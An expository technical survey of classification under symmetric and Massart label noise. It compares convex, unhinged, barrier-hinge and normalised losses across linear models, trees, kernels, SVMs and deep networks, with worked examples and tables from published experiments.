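1. Choose a region of the input space.
2. Find a simple rule that does better than chance on the weighted training examples in that region. The weight of an example is the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong label.
3. Add a multiple of this rule to the score inside the region, choosing the multiple that lowers the surrogate risk most.
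4. Recalculate the weights in the region and start again.

The choice of regions determines the model. If the region is always the whole input space, the result is a linear combination of simple rules. If it is one leaf of a decision tree, each round splits that leaf and the result is a larger tree. Other choices give nearest-neighbour classifiers, alternating decision trees (which add the predictions along several paths) and branching programs (which resemble trees whose branches can merge again). The loss and the general procedure stay the same.

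With linear rules, ModaBoost fails on the 2010 data, as the theorem implies. With the square loss, it reaches 50% error within two rounds, even without rotating the data. With trees, it succeeds in one round. The first step gives the whole tree a single constant score, and since two thirds of the noisy labels are positive, minimizing the logistic loss sets that score to ln 2 = 0.69, which is the ideal score for every example.

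That success is not very impressive, because all the labels are positive and a constant prediction is enough. A fairer test is the reflected version of the data, where half of the examples are negative and a constant term doesn't help the linear rule. A tree needs only one split, at x₁ = 0. With a third of the labels flipped, the logistic scores on the two sides are 0.69 and −0.69, and the error on clean labels is zero. Trees therefore keep their advantage on harder data than Mansour and colleagues used.

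They also prove a more general result for trees. Symmetric noise doesn't change which label is more common in a leaf, so for losses that treat the labels alike, the leaf's prediction stays the same at any noise rate below 1/2. For other losses, the noise rate must be lower, and the leaves may have to be purer. This result applies to a given tree, but noise can also change which splits the algorithm chooses. That doesn't happen with the square loss, because noise shrinks the benefit of every split by the same factor.

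Mansour and colleagues tested linear rules, trees and one-nearest-neighbour classifiers on the 2010 data. They combined each model with four proper losses, including one of their own that treats the labels differently, and varied γ and the noise rate. Trees and nearest neighbours recovered the Bayes prediction every time. Linear rules fell to 50% accuracy once γ was below a threshold that tended to rise with the noise rate.

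The data have only three distinct positions, and the learner trains on the whole distribution, so these experiments do not test how well a tree generalises from a noisy sample. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one example will reproduce every wrong label. ModaBoost's guarantees don't cover generalisation either, because they concern training examples. Their upper bound on the number of rounds trees need is also exponential in the number for linear rules, though trees may need far fewer in practice.

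### Whether the linear model is to blame

In the conference version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) conclude that the negative result comes from the class of linear separators. "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame," they write. In the preprint, they also blame the linear model, but argue that blaming the model alone would be as excessive as blaming the loss alone.

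The cautious version seems right, since trees succeed on the 2010 data with the logistic loss and linear rules succeed with the unhinged loss. Mansour and colleagues note that someone may want a linear rule because it is simple and easy to interpret, in which case changing the loss may be the only option.

The abstract of Long and Servedio's 2010 paper contrasts its negative result with boosters based on branching programs, which provably reach high accuracy despite symmetric noise. But it describes those boosters as outside the convex potential framework, so a reader could not tell whether they succeeded because of their model or because they did not minimise a convex potential. The later paper's main contribution is to separate these explanations, since ModaBoost minimises a convex potential and still succeeds with trees and branching programs.

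Mansour and colleagues also correct how others had used the theorem. They collected quotations from dozens of papers that cite it. Most say that convex losses or convex boosters cannot tolerate noise, without mentioning linear models. Only one, by the boosting researcher Robert Schapire, points to the limited set of rules available to the learner.

The positive result was less surprising because van Rooyen and colleagues had already proved that every calibrated loss is robust over all functions. They had also described a choice between changing to a non-convex loss, which is harder to minimise, and changing to a richer model, which needs more data. They proposed the unhinged loss to avoid both problems.

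### Kernels and bounded scores

A richer model can also help the unhinged loss where it is inaccurate with linear rules. One way to get one is to use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. The minimiser of the unhinged risk then scores a new input by a weighted vote,

s(x) = average of y′·k(x, x′) over the training examples (x′, y′).

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and σ is the width. The classifier remains robust because the unhinged loss is robust with every model class.

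In van Rooyen and colleagues' three-point example, the linear unhinged classifier gets (1, 2) wrong, and they state that a Gaussian kernel fixes this. With σ = 1, the classifier's scores at (1, 2), (1, −4) and (−1, 1) are 0.31, 0.33 and −0.31, so all three signs are correct. The distant point (1, −4) no longer dominates because its similarity to the other two is almost zero.

In their original form, the 2022 data have only positive labels, so every vote is positive and any Gaussian kernel classifies every example correctly. On the reflected version with γ = 0.05, the result depends on the kernel's width. The table gives the vote at each positive example; the votes at the reflected negative examples have the same size and the opposite sign.

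| Positive example | Share of the data | Vote, σ = 1 | Vote, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/8 | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| (0.05, 0.999) | 1/8 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| (0.05, −0.1) | 1/4 | −0.001 | 0.017 |

The error is still 50% at σ = 1 but zero at σ = 0.5. The wide kernel fails because (0.05, −0.1) and its negative mirror image are so close together that their contributions nearly cancel, and the distant examples determine the prediction.

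Van Rooyen and colleagues write that with a universal kernel, one whose combinations can approximate any continuous function, the unhinged loss recovers the optimal classifier as the sample grows. The Gaussian kernel is universal at every width, so the result at σ = 1 contradicts this. The kernel's flexibility goes unused because the unhinged minimiser is always the plain average of the votes, and changing the limit on its length only rescales the scores. For general accuracy, the width must shrink as the sample grows, as in the standard theory of kernel density estimates.

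With a smaller kernel width, fewer training examples influence each prediction, so flipped labels are less likely to cancel out, and in high dimensions most inputs have few close neighbours. The classifier must also store the whole training set and compare every new input with it, unless the learner replaces the kernel with an approximation such as random Fourier features.

The other remedy is to bound the training examples' scores instead of the weights. This works on the three-point example but not on the 2022 data. It keeps the loss robust because the constraint doesn't involve the labels.

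Bounding the scores replaces a simple average with a linear program, which has no closed-form solution but can be solved efficiently with standard software. Combining bounded scores with a Gaussian kernel would in principle correct the result on the reflected 2022 data at any width, because the kernel can produce scores of exactly 1 and −1 at any finite set of positions. But van Rooyen and colleagues warn that without a limit on the length of the weights, the theorem that reduces a kernel problem to a finite one no longer applies. And if every training input is unique, the kernel's flexibility lets the learner fit every flipped label.

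### Consistency within a model class

H-consistency is meant to replace calibration when the choice of model is restricted to a class H. A loss is H-consistent if driving its risk to the lowest value within H also drives the error to its lowest value there.

Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, compared two multiclass losses in the case where some member of H makes no errors. The Crammer–Singer loss is not consistent over all functions, yet minimising it with linear scores leads to zero error whenever a linear rule can achieve it. A multiclass version of LogitBoost's loss is consistent over all functions, but minimising it with linear scores leaves the error above a positive constant on some linearly separable data. Neither kind of consistency therefore implies the other. The guarantee for the Crammer–Singer loss assumes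 that the labels contain no errors, so it does not apply under symmetric noise.

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, dropped the assumption of zero error and gave bounds for learners that only approach the minimum. If H contains the Bayes classifier, their bounds have the form

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk + gap,

where both excesses are relative to the best member of H. The gap is the difference between the lowest surrogate risk in H and the average risk that would result from choosing the best member of H separately at each x. If H contains every function, one function can make all these choices at once, so the gap is zero and the bound reduces to the one for calibrated losses.

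On the 2010 data with γ = 0.05 and a third of the labels flipped, the lowest logistic risk of any linear rule is 0.670. Choosing a separate rule at each position would give 0.637, a gap of 0.034 when computed from unrounded values. Each misclassified example has a conditional risk at least 0.057 above its minimum, so the linear rule with the lowest risk has an error of at most 0.034/0.057, or 60%. Its actual error is 50%. The bound is correct and fairly close, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Under this bound, whether a surrogate suits a class depends on the size of the gap, which in turn depends on the data.

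### What a convex surrogate can achieve with linear rules

A guarantee is possible if the classes are well separated. Suppose that no input is longer than 1 and that some linear rule of length 1 gives every example a margin of at least γ on clean labels. Dividing the rule's scores by γ makes each hinge loss zero under the true label and at most 1 + 1/γ under a flipped one, so the noisy hinge risk is at most ρ(1 + 1/γ). The minimiser's risk is no higher, and its noisy error is at most its risk. Converting to clean labels gives

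clean error ≤ ρ/[γ(1 − 2ρ)].

The error is at most 25% with a margin of 0.5 and 10% noise. With a margin of 0.05, as on the 2010 data, the bound is 20% at 1% noise and above 100% at 10% noise. Ben-David, Loker, Srebro and Sridharan (2012), in *Minimizing the Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, study bounds of this kind, which relate a linear rule's error to the share of examples that the best rule fails to classify with margin γ. They show that the hinge loss has essentially the best such bound of any convex loss, so choosing another convex loss cannot remove the dependence on the margin.

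Linear rules can be learned efficiently, to any desired accuracy, from labels with symmetric noise. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Learning Noisy Linear Threshold Functions* (Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala, 1998) gives an algorithm for this, but the algorithm does more than minimise one convex loss.

Massart noise is harder because each example has its own flip rate, which can be anything up to a maximum ρ_max below 1/2. The Bayes classifier stays the same, but the learner does not know which labels are reliable. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for this problem that works for any distribution of the inputs. The algorithm assumes that some linear rule predicts every clean label correctly, and its error on noisy labels can be made as close to ρ_max as desired.

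They also show that minimising a single convex surrogate cannot provide this guarantee. Their algorithm minimises a convex loss repeatedly. After each round, it keeps the linear rule only for inputs with large scores and trains another on the rest. The result is a list of linear rules that apply to different regions, so the final classifier is also outside the linear class. In *Classification Under Misspecification*, Chen, Koehler, Moitra and Yau (2020) later reached the same error with a single linear rule, so a richer model is not strictly necessary.

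An error of ρ_max can still be far from the best possible. If a third of the examples have a flip rate of 40% and the rest have none, the Bayes classifier disagrees with 13% of the noisy labels, while the guarantee allows 40%. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren (2022) show that under a standard assumption from lattice cryptography, no efficient learner can guarantee an error much below ρ_max, even when the best linear rule has an error close to zero. This worst-case result doesn't rule out better performance on particular kinds of data.

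### Several labels for each example

Cheng and Duchi change the labels and leave the model and the loss alone. They collect m independent labels for each example, take a majority vote and train on the result. For linear rules and two classes, they prove that the error approaches that of the Bayes classifier as m grows, provided that

- some linear rule predicts the more probable label everywhere,
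- ties between the labels have probability zero, and
- the loss is calibrated over all functions and approaches zero as the margin grows.

The theorem extends to several classes and to any model class in which multiplying a score function by a positive number gives another member.

The proof works because voting makes the labels nearly deterministic. Some rule in the class then agrees with almost all the labels, and scaling up its scores brings the surrogate risk close to zero. A rule that gets many examples wrong can't have a risk that low. Voting in effect restores the error-free case, where convex potentials already work.

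The 2010 data show how many labels this can take. With γ = 0.05 and 10% noise, the minimiser of the logistic loss misclassifies half of the examples. A majority vote among three labels per example reduces the noise to 2.8%, and the minimiser then classifies all four examples correctly. If a third of the labels are wrong, the same result takes 19 labels per example. These figures are specific to this data set. For restricted classes, the theorem is asymptotic and doesn't give a number of labels that is always enough.

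Voting does not help the unhinged loss, which keeps falling below zero as the margin grows and so doesn't meet the third condition. On the 2022 data, the unhinged loss fails even with clean labels, while training with the logistic loss on those labels gives no errors. If several independent labels are available for each example, a loss that isn't robust may therefore be the better choice for a linear rule.

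A majority vote requires extra labelling, which might otherwise go towards new examples. The labels must also be independent given the input, because if all annotators make the same mistake about a certain kind of email, the vote will repeat it. Cheng and Duchi also consider voting among the labels of neighbouring examples, which needs no extra annotation but relies on nearby inputs usually having the same correct label.

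## Strong regularisation and results on ordinary data sets

Most linear learners minimise a loss plus a penalty on long weight vectors (regularisation), which limits how closely the model fits chance patterns in the sample. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty gives a support vector machine (SVM) the same solution as the unhinged loss. The SVM is then robust to symmetric noise without changing its loss, but it also makes the same mistakes as a classifier trained with the unhinged loss.

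### From hinge to unhinged

An SVM with linear scores minimises

average of max(0, 1 − z) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where |w| is the length of the weight vector and λ is the strength of the penalty. With the unhinged loss in place of the hinge loss, the minimiser is v/λ, where v is again the average of y·x. If no feature vector is longer than R and λ is at least R², the two minimisers are identical.

The vector v is an average of vectors no longer than R, so it is no longer than R either. The weights v/λ therefore give every example a score between −R²/λ and R²/λ, and so between −1 and 1. The hinge and unhinged losses are equal at margins up to 1, and the hinge loss is higher above 1. The SVM's objective is thus never below the unhinged objective, and the two are equal at v/λ. Since v/λ minimises the unhinged objective, it also minimises the SVM's.

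Smooth losses behave similarly because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval. Near zero, the logistic loss is roughly 0.693 − z/2. This line is off by 0.001 at a margin of 0.1, but by 1.8 at a margin of 5. A strong penalty keeps every score near zero, where all examples influence the weights almost equally, as they do under the unhinged loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that for any twice-differentiable convex potential and bounded features, the direction of the weights approaches that of v as λ grows. They credit Hastie and colleagues (2004) with the earlier observation that SVMs approach a nearest-centroid classifier.

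A stronger penalty makes the SVM more robust to label noise but less flexible, as Long and Servedio's two data sets show. With γ = 0.05 and a third of the labels flipped, an SVM on the 2010 data misclassifies half of the examples if λ is below 0.0125 and none if it is above. From about λ = 0.096, its solution is exactly the unhinged one, although the theorem guarantees this only from λ = 1. On the 2022 data with clean labels, the SVM classifies every example correctly if λ is below 0.0155 and misclassifies half of them if it is above. Values of λ between 0.0125 and 0.0155 therefore work for both data sets, but there is no guarantee that such a range exists in general.

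The theorem assumes a much stronger penalty than people normally use. Many SVM programs set the penalty through a parameter C, which equals 1/(nλ) for n examples. With 1,000 examples and R = 1, C must be at most 0.001 for the theorem to apply, while a common default is 1.

The form of the penalty matters too. A limit on |w₁| + |w₂| does not lead to the unhinged solution. With such a limit, the learner misclassified one of Long and Servedio's pair of examples at (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), whereas v classifies both correctly. The theorem also assumes that any constant term is penalised. If the constant is not penalised and one class is more common, a very strong penalty makes the SVM predict that class for every example.

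### Public data with flipped labels

Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the losses on seven public data sets. They flipped training labels at random, fitted linear scores, chose the threshold with the best training accuracy and measured the error on test data, repeating this 125 times at each noise rate. They aimed to show that the unhinged loss's robustness appears in practice, not that the loss is better. The table gives the mean error on two of the data sets, "splice" (DNA sequences) and "usps0v7" (handwritten zeros and sevens).

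| Data set | Loss | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| splice | Hinge | 5% | 15% | 21% | 25% | 31% | 48% |
| splice | Logistic | 4% | 5% | 8% | 14% | 28% | 47% |
| splice | Square | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 28% | 48% |
| splice | Unhinged | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 22% | 45% |
| usps0v7 | Hinge | 0% | 10% | 19% | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| usps0v7 | Logistic | 0% | 5% | 9% | 17% | 31% | 48% |
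| usps0v7 | Square | 0% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 47% |
| usps0v7 | Unhinged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 34% |

On usps0v7, the unhinged loss loses no accuracy on clean labels and is far more accurate than the other losses at 40% noise. On splice, its error on clean labels is 14 points higher than that of the hinge loss. If we interpolate linearly between the measured points, it overtakes the hinge loss at about 17% noise, but the logistic and square losses only at about 35%. Only 24% of the splice examples are positive, so a rule that always predicts the negative class has an error of 24%. At 40% noise, the unhinged loss beats that rule by just 2 points.

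None of the seven data sets produced the 50% error that Long and Servedio constructed. The highest error of the unhinged loss on clean labels was 20%, on a set of radar measurements called "ionosphere". But its error was 7 percentage points higher than that of the logistic loss there, 7 points higher on the "spambase" emails and 15 points higher on "splice". A sizeable drop in accuracy on clean data is therefore fairly common.

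The square loss with linear scores is provably robust to symmetric noise, yet its error on usps0v7 rises from 0% to 30%. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so most of this rise must come from the limited sample. The logistic loss is not robust, but its error stays within 4 points of the square loss's throughout the table. So on these data, noise seems to increase error mainly by making the sample less informative, and much less by moving the minimiser.

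The unhinged loss is less affected by this because it uses the average v unchanged. The square loss multiplies v by the inverse of the matrix A, the average of xxᵀ, which magnifies sampling errors in directions where the features hardly vary. Images have many such directions because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A penalty on the weights reduces this magnification, and a very strong penalty removes it.

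A well-chosen penalty might therefore have closed much of the gap. Van Rooyen and colleagues report only one regularisation strength, λ = 10⁻¹⁶, for their simulation on the 2010 data, and they mention no tuning for the public data. Tuning doesn't require clean labels, because symmetric noise preserves the order of classifiers' error rates. On usps0v7 at 40% noise, the 37-point gap between the hinge and unhinged losses shrinks to about 7 points when measured on noisy labels, a difference that is usually detectable with a few hundred held-out examples.

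The appendix to van Rooyen and colleagues' paper adds a synthetic data set with 20 features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is positive if the first five features add up to more than 2.5, and the other fifteen are irrelevant. On clean labels, the error is 5% with the unhinged loss, 2% with the hinge loss and 1% with the logistic loss. The unhinged loss does better than the hinge loss at 10% label noise (6% error against 13%) but worse at 40% (23% against 17%).

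That reversal is doubtful. As described, the two classes are equally common, so one minus the AUC can be at most twice the error. For the hinge loss at 40% noise, the reported values break this limit, with one minus the AUC at 0.44 and the error at 0.17. The simulated classes were probably unequal, in which case the hinge loss may have reached 17% error mostly by predicting the more common class.

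### When the average is a good classifier

Long and Servedio were not surprised that the unhinged loss does reasonably well on natural data, because with linear scores it is closely related to naive Bayes. That method treats the features as independent within each class. Suppose that each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction, and write μ₊ and μ₋ for the class means. The logarithm of the odds that x is positive is then

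(μ₊ − μ₋)·x/σ² + a constant.

If the classes are equally common, v is half of μ₊ − μ₋, so minimising the unhinged loss gives the ideal direction and only the threshold still has to be set. The textbook chapter *Vector Space Classification* gives the same condition for centroid classifiers of documents, saying that they are inaccurate unless the classes are roughly spheres of similar radius.

The synthetic data set "twonorm", which Revow (1996) implemented from an example by Leo Breiman, meets this condition exactly. It has 20 features with unit variance and class means at (a, …, a) and (−a, …, −a), where a = 2/√20. Each mean is 2 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the lowest possible error is 2.3%. The unhinged loss reaches this error with enough data. With 1,000 training examples and 40% of the labels flipped, random errors tilt v by about 19 degrees, which raises the expected error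 only to about 3%.

Stretched classes give an unfavourable case. In one example, the first feature averages 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 4, and the two features are independent within each class. The second feature has the larger difference in means but is a much weaker predictor of the label.

| Method | Direction of the weights | Error |
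|---|---|---|
| Unhinged loss | (1, 2) | 27% |
| Unhinged loss, each feature rescaled to unit variance | (1, 0.125) | 4% |
| Square loss | (1, 0.031) | 2% |

The unhinged loss gives the second feature twice the weight of the first, and the second feature's large spread dominates the score. Rescaling the features fixes most of the problem and doesn't affect robustness, because it uses no labels. If the features are correlated, rescaling them one at a time is not enough. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that after whitening, a linear transformation that makes A the identity matrix, the unhinged and square losses have the same solution. Whitening would remove the error caused by the stretching but bring back the square loss's sensitivity to sampling error.

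Classes with unequal spread pose a different problem. In a companion example, which Revow's *Ringnorm dataset* also takes from Breiman, one class is centred at the origin with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, and the other is centred 2 units away with a standard deviation of 1. The unhinged loss finds the best linear direction, but even with the best threshold the error is 23%, compared with 1.3% for the ideal curved boundary. No linear rule does better than 23%, so changing the loss would not help.

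Unequal class sizes can also distort the average. In the "housing" data only 7% of examples are positive, so v is 0.07μ₊ − 0.93μ₋, and its direction depends mostly on where the negatives lie relative to the origin. This probably explains why the unhinged loss does worse than chance at ranking in the appendix's clean-label results. It ranks a random positive below a random negative 69% of the time, compared with 15% for the logistic loss. Its error is still only 5%, the same as for the logistic loss, mainly because positives are so rare. Subtracting the overall mean from the features would make v proportional to μ₊ − μ₋ again, also without using any labels.

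### Small networks and the barrier hinge loss

The barrier hinge loss that Charoenphakdee and colleagues proposed, which is symmetric only for margins between −r and r, has the formula

ℓ(z) = max(−b(r + z) + r, b(z − r), r − z),

where r is positive and b is greater than 1. The symmetric stretch is the line r − z, and b sets the steepness on either side of it. With their settings of r = 50 and b = 200, the loss is 49 at a margin of 1 and 51 at −1, but 200 at a margin of 51, although that prediction is correct. They describe it as a softly constrained version of the unhinged loss.

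The constraint doesn't fix every failure of the unhinged loss. On the 2022 data with γ = 0.05 and linear scores, the minimiser of the barrier hinge loss points in the same direction as the unhinged minimiser with bounded scores, and it still misclassifies half of the examples.

In their main experiments they trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units on nine data sets. Each run used 500 examples labelled positive, 500 labelled negative and 500 clean test examples, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. The heaviest noise is the mixture used for the twonorm results given earlier, in which about 41% of the positives and 39% of the negatives have the wrong label. The table gives the balanced accuracy for five of the data sets.

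| Data set | Logistic, clean | Unhinged, clean | Barrier, clean | Logistic, noisy | Unhinged, noisy | Barrier, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twonorm | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.2% | 80.2% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| waveform | 91.2% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| spambase | 92.2% | 89.0% | 89.4% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| phoneme | 82.0% | 76.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| mushroom | 99.9% | 91.0% | 98.3% | 81.3% | 91.1% | 93.4% |

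On twonorm, the unhinged loss reaches the theoretical limit of 97.7% on clean labels. On the other eight data sets it trails the logistic loss by 1.4 to 8.9 points. The paper's main text describes the clean results as not significantly different, but every one of these gaps except the smallest, on "adult", is several times the standard errors in the paper's appendix. Under the heaviest noise, the unhinged loss beats the logistic loss on eight data sets and matches it on phoneme.

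The sigmoid loss is also symmetric, but on clean labels it is never more than 3.1 points behind the logistic loss, and under the heaviest noise it is ahead on all nine data sets. Symmetry alone therefore can't explain most of the unhinged loss's shortfall on clean data. These experiments all use artificial noise that closely fits the theory, so they don't show how much these losses would help with human annotators' mistakes.

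The barrier mattered most in convolutional networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. With the unhinged loss, balanced accuracy was 50.2% even on clean labels, which is no better than guessing. The barrier hinge loss reached 97.8% on clean labels and 92.8% under the heaviest noise, while the logistic loss fell from 99.1% to 64.0%. The unhinged loss did better in networks trained for ranking, with an AUC of 85.0% on clean labels. Shifting every score equally doesn't change the ranking, which suggests that part of the failure comes from the network pushing all its scores in the same direction.

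## Why robust losses underfit in deep networks

A large neural network can usually represent a good classifier, even when a linear model may not. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, trained one network design with several losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using clean labels. With cross-entropy, the network fitted 99.97% of the training images and classified 71% of the test images correctly. With the mean absolute error (MAE), which is symmetric and therefore robust, it fitted only 10% of the training images. Since the network can represent a good classifier, training with MAE must be failing to find it.

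### The gradient on the labelled class

A network for K classes gives each class a score. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities by dividing each e^(s_k) by the sum of all K exponentials. Let p be the probability of the labelled class. Cross-entropy is −ln p. MAE, in the version Ghosh and colleagues use, is 2 − 2p.

Gradient descent moves each score in proportion to the slope of the loss. A small increase in the labelled class's score raises p at the rate p(1 − p). Each unit of p lowers cross-entropy by 1/p and MAE by 2. The gradient on the labelled class's score therefore has size

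cross-entropy: (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p,

MAE: 2 × p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p).

| Probability of the labelled class, p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| MAE | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1/K. With ten classes, MAE's initial gradient is 0.18, a fifth of cross-entropy's 0.9. With 100 classes, it is 0.02, a fiftieth of cross-entropy's 0.99.

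The delay this causes grows quickly with the number of classes. Suppose training could change only the labelled class's score, at a speed equal to the gradient. Raising p from chance level to 0.5 would then take 3.1 units of time with cross-entropy and 6.6 with MAE for ten classes, 5.6 and 54 for 100 classes, and 7.9 and 506 for 1,000 classes.

Predictions start out equal across classes only on average. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) found that an untrained image network already favours some classes over others. Under MAE, the classes it disfavours start with even smaller gradients.

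The small gradient at low p also makes MAE robust to wrong labels. Once a network has learned what cats look like, a cat labelled "truck" has a low p, so it contributes very little to training under MAE. But an unusual truck with the correct label may have an equally low p, and each loss then gives both photographs the same gradient, because it depends only on p. At p = 0.01, that gradient is 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.02 for MAE. At the start of training with 100 classes, nearly every example has a p near 0.01 and therefore a small MAE gradient, however easy it is and whether or not its label is correct.

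### Early measurements with MAE

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, were among the first to measure this underfitting. On clean CIFAR-10, MAE took much longer than cross-entropy to converge and ended with lower accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100, MAE's best test accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

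They used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so uniformly small gradients alone should not have slowed training much. The relative weight of different examples and the random variation between batches probably mattered too.

With noisy labels, they replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Data set | Loss | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
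|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | Cross-entropy | 93.2% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAE | 80.4% | 79.3% | 82.4% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Cross-entropy | 87.0% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 83.7% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Cross-entropy | 58.7% | 48.2% | 37.4% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MAE | 15.8% | 9.0% | 7.7% | 3.8% |

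The robust loss did worse in all twelve comparisons. However, each figure comes from the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out noisy data. This helps cross-entropy because it excludes whatever the network memorised later.

### Any loss can be made symmetric

If MAE were the only symmetric loss for networks, its slow training might be an unlucky feature of one formula. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that there are many others. They divide a loss by its sum over all possible labels:

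normalised loss under label k = loss under label k / sum of the losses under all K labels.

The K normalised losses always add up to 1, so the new loss is symmetric and therefore robust to symmetric noise. If a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, cross-entropy is 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30, depending on the label. Dividing each by their total, 4.27, gives 0.08, 0.38 and 0.54. Normalising MAE only divides it by a constant, because its sum over the classes is constant.

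The method only requires the loss to be positive. It can be applied to cross-entropy because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so every value of cross-entropy is finite and the division is always possible. Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, say instead that the method works only for bounded losses and so not for cross-entropy.

Ma and colleagues then found that the resulting networks were often inaccurate. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, normalised cross-entropy showed no sign of overfitting but was less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy, and MAE did not converge. The underfitting persisted when they changed the learning rate, its schedule, the weight penalty and the number of epochs.

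They show their results for these losses on their own only in graphs, but Ou and Zhang give numbers. Ou and Zhang quote the 80% results for the two cross-entropy losses from Zhou and colleagues (2021).

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, clean, training images | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0% | 71.0% | 99.97% | 7.6% |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 91.2% | 29.7% | 31.6% | 8.6% |
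| MAE | 91.9% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 1.0% |

Normalising cross-entropy lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 41 percentage points when the labels are clean and raises it by one point at 80% noise. At that noise level, MAE reaches 1.0% accuracy, the same as random guessing would give.

Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't solve the problem. Ma and colleagues tried factors of up to 20 for MAE on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, and MAE still failed to converge. This may be because a larger factor scales the gradient equally at every p, so the gradient at p = 0.5 is still 25 times the gradient at p = 0.01, as in the gradient table. A step size large enough at p = 0.01 may be far too large at p = 0.5.

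Ma and colleagues attribute the underfitting of normalised cross-entropy to its denominator. The loss has the form P/(P + Q), where P is the cross-entropy of the labelled class and Q is the sum of the cross-entropies of the other classes. The loss can therefore fall because Q rises, without any increase in p, the probability of the labelled class. They are right about this, but they also state that Q is largest when the other classes are equally probable, when in fact it is smallest there for a given p. Suppose the labelled class has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. The network predicts the right class, and the normalised loss is 0.28. If the other two change to 0.5 and 0.1, the network predicts the wrong class, but the loss falls to 0.23.

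As the smallest probability shrinks further towards zero, the loss approaches zero, its minimum, but the prediction remains wrong. Normalised cross-entropy is therefore symmetric but not classification-calibrated when there are three or more classes. This may matter less in practice than in theory. Even when the smallest probability is one in a million, the wrong prediction has a loss of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for a correct prediction with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The network's 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 also shows that training can avoid these bad solutions.

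Ma and colleagues suggest that MAE underfits for a similar reason. The reason can't be identical, because MAE depends only on p and so can't fall while p stays constant.

Normalisation makes every positive loss robust to symmetric noise, so this robustness is of little help in choosing a loss. Even −ln(1 − p), which trains the network to rule out the labelled class, becomes robust when normalised.

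### Losses as weights on examples

Researchers at first disagreed about how MAE treats its training examples. Zhang and Sabuncu wrote that it treats them all equally, whereas cross-entropy emphasises the difficult ones. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) argued instead that MAE emphasises uncertain examples, those with probability p near 0.5. The two papers differ because they measure the gradient with respect to different quantities. MAE's slope with respect to p is the same for every example, but its slope with respect to the scores, which the network computes directly, is 2p(1 − p). The second slope is the one that matters for how far each example moves the scores.

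Ou and Zhang turned this into a general account. They measure how well a network has learned an example by

Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below it. For any loss that depends only on p, the gradient on the scores equals a weight multiplied by the gradient of Δ. The gradient of Δ has the same total size for every example: it raises the labelled class's score by 1 and lowers the other scores by a total of 1. Such losses therefore agree on the direction in which an example should move the scores and differ only in the weight they give it. The weight is 1 − p for cross-entropy and, up to a constant factor, p(1 − p) for MAE. As training changes p, the weights change too, so each loss implicitly defines a curriculum, a schedule of which examples to emphasise and when.

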